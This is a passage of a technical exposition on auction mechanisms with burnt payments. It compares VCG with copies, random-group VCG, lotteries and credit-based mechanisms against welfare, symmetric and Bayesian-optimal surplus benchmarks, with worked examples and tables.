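VCG with copies and capacity caps both guarantee buyers a surplus of at least a fraction of order $1/\log n$ of the best possible welfare. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no truthful mechanism can always give the buyers all of the welfare. How good a ratio is therefore depends on the benchmark it uses and on how close any mechanism could come to that benchmark.

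### Compared with the best possible welfare

Hartline and Roughgarden prove their lower bound with one item and $n$ buyers whose values are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so $F(v)=1-e^{-v}$. As shown earlier, a buyer's expected utility is the expected value of $(1-F(v))/f(v)$ times the chance of winning. For this distribution, $(1-F(v))/f(v)$ is always 1, so a buyer's expected utility equals their chance of winning. These chances add up to at most 1, so the expected surplus is at most 1, even if the designer knows the distribution. A free lottery achieves this bound.

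Expected welfare is the average of the highest value. The lowest of the $n$ values averages $1/n$. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that the amounts by which the other values exceed the lowest are again exponential with mean 1. The next gap therefore averages $1/(n-1)$, and so on up to the highest value, whose average is

$$H_n=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n.$$

If a mechanism had an approximation ratio of $\alpha$ for all values, its surplus here would average at least $H_n/\alpha$. Since the average is at most 1, $\alpha$ is at least $H_n$, which is 1.5 for two buyers and about 7.5 for 1,024. The bound of 21 for VCG with copies and 1,024 buyers is therefore less than three times the best possible ratio. The lower bound also applies to sales of several items, because all the buyers may want the same one.

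If the seller has $k$ identical units and each buyer wants one, the best expected surplus is $k$, while the $k$ highest values add up on average to

$$k\left(1+\frac1{k+1}+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

The ratio is therefore at least the expression in brackets, which is of order $1+\log(n/k)$. Hartline and Roughgarden match this order by adapting their single-item lottery. The adapted lottery draws a random power of two between $k$ and $n$, takes that many of the highest bidders, and gives the units to $k$ of them at random. Its ratio is at most $2(1+\log_2(n/k))$ when $k$ and $n$ are powers of two. With 1,024 buyers and 16 units, this upper bound is 14 and the lower bound is about 5.1. A free lottery among all the buyers guarantees only a ratio of $n/k$, which is 64 in this example.

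### Two buyers

For two buyers, Ezra and colleagues find the best possible ratio, 3/2, for any number of items and any valuations in which extra items never reduce a bundle's value. Their mechanism runs VCG with probability 1/3 and otherwise gives all the items for free to a buyer chosen at random. Hartline and Roughgarden had used the same mixture for a single item.

Let $W$ be the best possible welfare, and let $v_1(M)$ and $v_2(M)$ be the buyers' values for the whole set of items. Under VCG, buyer 1's utility is $W-v_2(M)$, because buyer 2 would get everything if buyer 1 were absent. Buyer 2's utility is $W-v_1(M)$. VCG therefore leaves a surplus of $2W-v_1(M)-v_2(M)$, and the free gift leaves $(v_1(M)+v_2(M))/2$ on average. The mixture leaves

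$$\frac13\big(2W-v_1(M)-v_2(M)\big)+\frac23\cdot\frac{v_1(M)+v_2(M)}2=\frac23W.$$

Suppose Ada values the morning slot on the telescope at 10, the evening slot at 4 and both at 12, while Ben wants only the morning slot, which he values at 7. VCG gives Ada both slots for 7, which leaves a surplus of 5. The free gift leaves an average surplus of 9.5. The mixture leaves an average of 8, which is two thirds of the maximum welfare of 12.

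No mechanism can do better, because $H_2=3/2$. With two buyers, selling many items is therefore no harder than selling one, at least if we ignore the work of finding the best allocation.

### Any number of buyers and any valuations

For more buyers, Fotakis and colleagues achieve a surplus ratio that grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. They also achieve a constant ratio for social welfare, but welfare counts value before payments, so the constant ratio is not a guarantee about surplus. Ezra and colleagues point out that a seller with $m$ items and $n$ buyers could get about the same surplus guarantee by selling all the items as one package with Hartline and Roughgarden's lottery. At most $m$ buyers can receive anything, so the best welfare is at most $m$ times the highest value for the package, and the lottery's ratio is of order $m\log n$.

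*Combinatorial Pen Testing* (Ganesh and Hartline, 2023) studies a problem that is equivalent when each buyer either wins or loses. Someone must choose pens with plenty of ink, but can measure a pen's ink only by using it up in writing. The ink corresponds to a buyer's value and the writing to a burnt payment. The paper's method turns certain auctions into pen tests, but the guarantee is weaker by an extra factor of about $\ln n$.

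According to Goldner and colleagues, Ezra's later mechanism for arbitrary valuations, from *Money Burning Mechanism Design* (2026), has a ratio of exactly $H_n$. The exponential example shows that this is the best possible ratio.

In an auction, extending the two-buyer mixture is enough to achieve this ratio:

1. Draw a group size $k$ from $1,\dots,n$, choosing each $k$ with probability $1/(kH_n)$.
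2. Choose $k$ buyers at random, without looking at the reports.
3. Run VCG among those buyers. The others receive nothing and pay nothing.

For two buyers, this is the earlier mixture, which gives one buyer everything for free with probability 2/3 and runs VCG on both with probability 1/3.

To calculate the surplus, let $W(S)$ be the best welfare when only the group $S$ takes part. Under VCG, buyer $i$'s utility is $W(S)-W(S\setminus\{i\})$, so a group of $k$ buyers has a total surplus of

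$$k\,W(S)-\sum_{i\in S}W(S\setminus\{i\}).$$

Let $\overline W_k$ be the average of $W(S)$ over all groups of $k$ buyers. Removing a random buyer from a random group of $k$ leaves a random group of $k-1$, so the surplus for groups of size $k$ averages $k(\overline W_k-\overline W_{k-1})$. The probability $1/(kH_n)$ cancels the factor $k$, and the expected surplus is

$$\frac1{H_n}\sum_{k=1}^n\big(\overline W_k-\overline W_{k-1}\big)=\frac{\overline W_n}{H_n}.$$

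Since $\overline W_n$ is the best welfare with all the buyers, the ratio is exactly $H_n$.

For one item and buyers with values 10, 9, 4 and 1, $H_4=25/12$ and the calculation is:

| Group size | Probability | Average highest value | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 24% | 8.67 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 16% | 9.75 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 12% | 10 | 1 |

The expected surplus is 4.8, compared with about 4.17 for VCG with one, two or four copies.

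If $k$ identical units are for sale and each buyer wants one, the seller can also achieve the exact lower bound from the exponential example. The seller draws a group of at least $k$ buyers, choosing size $k$ with probability proportional to 1 and each larger size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s$. A group of $k$ buyers gets its units for free, so its average surplus is $\overline W_k$. The larger groups contribute the remaining $\overline W_n-\overline W_k$. With 1,024 buyers and 16 units, this lowers the ratio from 14 to about 5.1.

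### What remains of the case for copies

The random-group mechanism has a better guarantee than VCG with copies and works for a wider class of valuations. With 1,024 unit-demand buyers, its ratio is about 7.5, compared with 16 for VCG with copies, even with the better choice of $r$. The payment bound for VCG with copies requires gross substitutes valuations, while the calculation for random groups requires only that valuations are nonnegative.

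It also needs no rounding, because VCG allocates only items that exist. Rounding prevented the copies mechanism from covering additive buyers who want overlapping bundles. Once the seller has drawn the group, the mechanism is ordinary VCG, so it is universally truthful even for several different items.

Using copies has no computational advantage either. Both mechanisms need an exactly optimal allocation, but the random-group mechanism computes it for fewer buyers and without extra items. If the exact optimum is too hard to compute, the seller can run VCG over a fixed range of allocations instead. The same calculation then applies to the best welfare within the range, so a range with a welfare ratio of $\alpha$ gives a surplus ratio of at most $\alpha H_n$. For example, with subadditive buyers, the range of allocations that give each buyer at most one item, or give one buyer everything, has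 a surplus ratio of at most $2\sqrt m\,H_n$. Goldner and colleagues report that Ezra also gives reductions from truthful mechanisms for welfare to mechanisms for surplus.

Using copies can still leave buyers more surplus than the random-group mechanism for some values. If four buyers value an item at 10, 1, 1 and 1, using one, two or four copies with equal probability leaves about 5.58 on average, while the random-group mechanism again leaves 4.8. But if all four value it at 10, using copies leaves only 3.33, while the random-group mechanism still leaves 4.8.

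Excluding buyers can seem wasteful when there is little competition. With 1,024 buyers, each takes part only about 13% of the time. The seller can reduce the waste by letting the excluded buyers choose, in a fixed order and for free, from the items the participating buyers have no use for. This doesn't affect anyone's incentives, because participating buyers don't care what the excluded buyers get, and an excluded buyer's report affects only what that buyer and later ones receive. If every buyer wants a different item, they all get their items for free.

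VCG with copies had a better ratio when buyers' favourite items were spread out, but random groups can use that assumption too. With 1,000 unit-demand buyers and 500 items, the copies mechanism had a ratio of at most 8. Suppose the seller never draws a group of 158 buyers or fewer, and chooses each larger size with probability proportional to $1/k$. The expected surplus is then

$$\frac{\overline W_{1000}-\overline W_{158}}{H_{1000}-H_{158}}.$$

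On average, a group of 158 buyers can get at most 15.8% of the total value of everyone's favourites, while all the buyers together can get at least 31.6%. The numerator is therefore at least half the best expected welfare, and the ratio is less than 3.7.

For divisible goods, the guarantee for random groups also holds for valuations where capacity caps fail. In the earlier example with two buyers who needed the whole good, the cap left no surplus, but the mixture for two buyers leaves $20/3$. However, caps never exclude a buyer by chance. With equal linear values and a small enough cap, for example, everyone gets an equal share for free, whereas random groups may give the whole good to one person.

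### Compared with the best symmetric mechanism

The best welfare is a demanding benchmark, because no mechanism can reach it for all values. Hartline and Roughgarden propose another, which Ezra and colleagues also use. For each distribution $F$, they consider the mechanism that treats buyers symmetrically and would leave the most expected surplus if all the buyers' values were independent draws from $F$. The benchmark, $\mathcal G$, is the greatest surplus that any of these mechanisms leaves when run on the actual values.

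It matters that $\mathcal G$ includes only symmetric rules. For exponential values, always giving the item to the first buyer for free is as good on average as a lottery. If $\mathcal G$ included such a rule for each buyer, one of them would give the item to the buyer with the highest value, and $\mathcal G$ would again equal the best welfare.

For identical units and buyers who want one each, Hartline and Roughgarden achieve a constant ratio to $\mathcal G$, however many buyers there are. They first show that a lottery at a single price $p$ can always reach at least half of $\mathcal G$. In such a lottery, every buyer with a value of at least $p$ can buy at that price, and the seller chooses at random if too many want to. To find a good price without giving buyers a reason to lie, their mechanism splits the buyers randomly into two groups:

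1. Find the price at which a lottery would leave the second group the most surplus.
2. With probability 1/2, run a lottery at that price in the first group.
3. Otherwise, sell the units in the first group to the highest bidders, who each pay the highest losing bid.

Members of the first group can't affect the price in step 2, and members of the second group never receive anything. Step 3 covers cases where one buyer's value is far above the rest, so the second group's values reveal little about the best price for the first. Hartline and Roughgarden did not try to optimise the constant, but they expect a ratio below 10 to need a different approach.

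This result is consistent with the lower bound of $H_n$. When values are exponentially distributed, no mechanism has an expected surplus above 1, so the expected value of $\mathcal G$ is at most a constant, while the best welfare grows with $H_n$.

With two buyers and one item, $\mathcal G$ is the better of a second-price auction and a free lottery. If $v_1\ge v_2$,

$$\mathcal G=\max\Big\{v_1-v_2,\ \frac{v_1+v_2}2\Big\}.$$

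Hartline and Roughgarden left open the best possible ratio to this benchmark, and Ezra and colleagues show that it is 5/4. Their mechanism has two cases:

- If $v_1>3v_2$, the higher bidder wins with probability 4/5 and pays $5v_2/4$. Otherwise the lower bidder wins for free.
- If $v_1\le3v_2$, each buyer wins with probability 1/2 and pays a fifth of the other's bid.

Honest bidding is optimal by Myerson's lemma. If the rival bids $b$, a buyer's chance of winning rises from 1/5 to 1/2 when the buyer's bid reaches $b/3$, and to 4/5 when it reaches $3b$. The expected payment must therefore be $0.3\times b/3=b/10$ after the first jump and $b/10+0.3\times3b=b$ after the second. Dividing by the chances of winning gives the prices a winning buyer pays, $b/5$ and $5b/4$.

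In both cases, the surplus is exactly $\frac45\mathcal G$. The next table compares it with the surplus from the earlier mixture, which is always two thirds of the higher value.

| Values | $\mathcal G$ | Mixture with ratio 3/2 to welfare | Mechanism with ratio 5/4 to $\mathcal G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 9.5 | 6.67 | 7.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 9 | 6.67 | 7.2 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |

The mechanism with the smaller ratio leaves less surplus in the last row. Its ratio to welfare there is 1.875, so a seller can't choose between the two mechanisms just by comparing 5/4 with 3/2.

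The proof that 5/4 is optimal again uses exponential values. Let $y$ be the lower value and $x$ the gap between the two. Then $\mathcal G=\max\{x,\,y+x/2\}$, and for a given $y$ its average over $x$ is

$$y+\frac12+\frac12e^{-2y}.$$

The lower of the two values, $y$, is exponential with mean 1/2, so $e^{-2y}$ also averages 1/2. The average of $\mathcal G$ is therefore $\frac12+\frac12+\frac14=\frac54$, while no mechanism averages more than 1.

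Hartline and Roughgarden had claimed a lower bound of 4/3, which the new mechanism would violate. Ezra and colleagues trace the contradiction to an arithmetic error in the earlier proof, which gives the surplus of the second-price auction as $v_1-v_2/2$ instead of $v_1-v_2$ and so makes the average benchmark too large. The error doesn't affect the $H_n$ bound, which doesn't use $\mathcal G$.

### Compared with the best surplus for known distributions

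If the seller knows the distribution of each buyer's valuation, a natural benchmark is the greatest expected surplus that any mechanism could achieve with that knowledge. With one item, Hartline and Roughgarden's virtual values give the exact optimum. With several items, the optimum can be very complicated. Cai and colleagues cite a result that, even with one buyer and two items, the optimal mechanism may need to offer infinitely many options if the seller limits how often, on average, the buyer can receive each item.

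In 2026, two papers showed that simple mechanisms can nevertheless guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum. Both start by splitting a buyer's expected utility in the optimal mechanism into two parts. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the buyer's utilities for two independent draws of their valuation. The average of two numbers is the smaller one plus half the difference, so

$$\mathbf E[u]=\mathbf E[\min\{u,u'\}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf E\,|u-u'|.$$

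The first term is large when the buyer gets about the same utility from every draw, so there is little reason to burn payments to find out how much the buyer values the items. The second term is large when utility varies widely. For example, if a buyer's utility is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise zero, the average utility is 1, but the first term is only 0.01. Prices help here by directing items to the rare buyers with high values.

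**Prices or free lotteries.** Goldner and colleagues study unit-demand buyers whose values are independent across buyers and items. A seller with only one buyer could simply give them their favourite item for free, so the difficulty comes entirely from competition. Goldner and colleagues represent competition by limiting each buyer's average chance of receiving each item. They solve a separate problem for each buyer under these limits, then combine the solutions:

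1. Use the distributions to set each buyer either a price for every item or a probability with which each item is available for free.
2. Let each buyer choose their favourite option.
3. If several buyers choose the same item, select one of them so that, on average, a request has the same chance of success whichever item it is for.

The free lotteries cover the first term of the split and the prices cover the second. The better of the two versions, or a random mixture of them, has a ratio of about 5.67. If all the values come from the same distribution, the ratio is $2e/(e-1)\approx3.16$. If each buyer draws all their item values from one distribution, but the distribution differs between buyers, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to $2e/(e-1)$. The seller can compute these mechanisms in polynomial time.

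As in Goldner and Lundy's mechanism, choosing one's favourite is optimal only on average over the other buyers' values, a weaker property called Bayesian incentive compatibility.

Cai and colleagues allow submodular valuations generated from one independent signal per item. They use whichever of two mechanisms is better for the known distributions. One uses an artificial currency, and the other sells each item in its own auction with burnt payments. In these auctions, additive buyers keep everything they win, but other buyers may take only their best offer, which keeps truthful reporting optimal.

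The second mechanism burns nothing. Each buyer receives a budget of credits that are worthless elsewhere, divides them among the items after learning their valuation, and wins each item with probability equal to their share of the credits on it. The seller also places a few credits on every item on each buyer's behalf to ensure an equilibrium exists.

Suppose a buyer has 10 credits and wants A and B, on which the others have placed 5 and 15. The buyer can get each item with probability 1/3 by placing 2.5 on A and 7.5 on B. In general, a buyer with budget $B$ can get each item in a bundle with probability at least $B/(B+q)$, where $q$ is the number of credits the others place on that bundle on average. A submodular buyer can therefore get at least the same fraction of the bundle's value in expectation.

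For additive buyers, the optimum is at most $K+D$, where $D$ is the second term of the split, summed over the buyers, and $K$ is an upper bound on the first. Cai and colleagues prove that the currency leaves a surplus of at least about $K/2$ and that the best separate auctions leave at least $D$. The optimum is therefore at most about twice the first surplus plus the second, which gives the better of the two mechanisms a ratio of about 3. For submodular buyers, the ratio is 3.80.

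Neither mechanism is enough alone. With one item, the currency mechanism cannot identify a rare buyer with a very high value, as explained earlier. With many items, separate auctions capture only a vanishing fraction of the optimum for some distributions.

The currency mechanism's guarantee holds in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, where each buyer's bids are optimal on average given how the others bid. It is not a guarantee of truthfulness, because the mechanism doesn't ask buyers to report their values. The budgets depend on the optimal mechanism, so the seller must know enough about that mechanism to calculate them.

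A constant ratio to the optimal surplus isn't always a stronger guarantee than a ratio of $H_n$ to welfare. Surplus can never exceed welfare, so the random-group mechanism also has a ratio of at most $H_n$ to the optimal surplus. This makes its guarantee better when there are few buyers:

| Buyers | Constant ratio | $H_n$ is smaller for up to |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand, independent values | 5.67 (Goldner and colleagues) | 161 buyers |
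| Unit-demand, identical distributions | 3.16 (Goldner and colleagues) | 12 buyers |
| Submodular, independent signals | 3.80 (Cai and colleagues) | 24 buyers |
| Additive, independent values | 3 (Cai and colleagues) | 10 buyers |

VCG is also fast for unit-demand and additive buyers, so a seller with a few dozen unit-demand buyers and varied distributions can get the better guarantee without knowing those distributions. Each buyer does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. For submodular buyers, finding the exact optimum may take too long, and restricting the range would raise the ratio. With thousands of buyers, the constant ratios are smaller than $H_n$, but the $H_n$ guarantee is still stronger when there is one item and values are exponential. In that case, the random-group mechanism achieves the optimal expected surplus of 1, while a ratio of 5.67 guarantees only about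 0.18.
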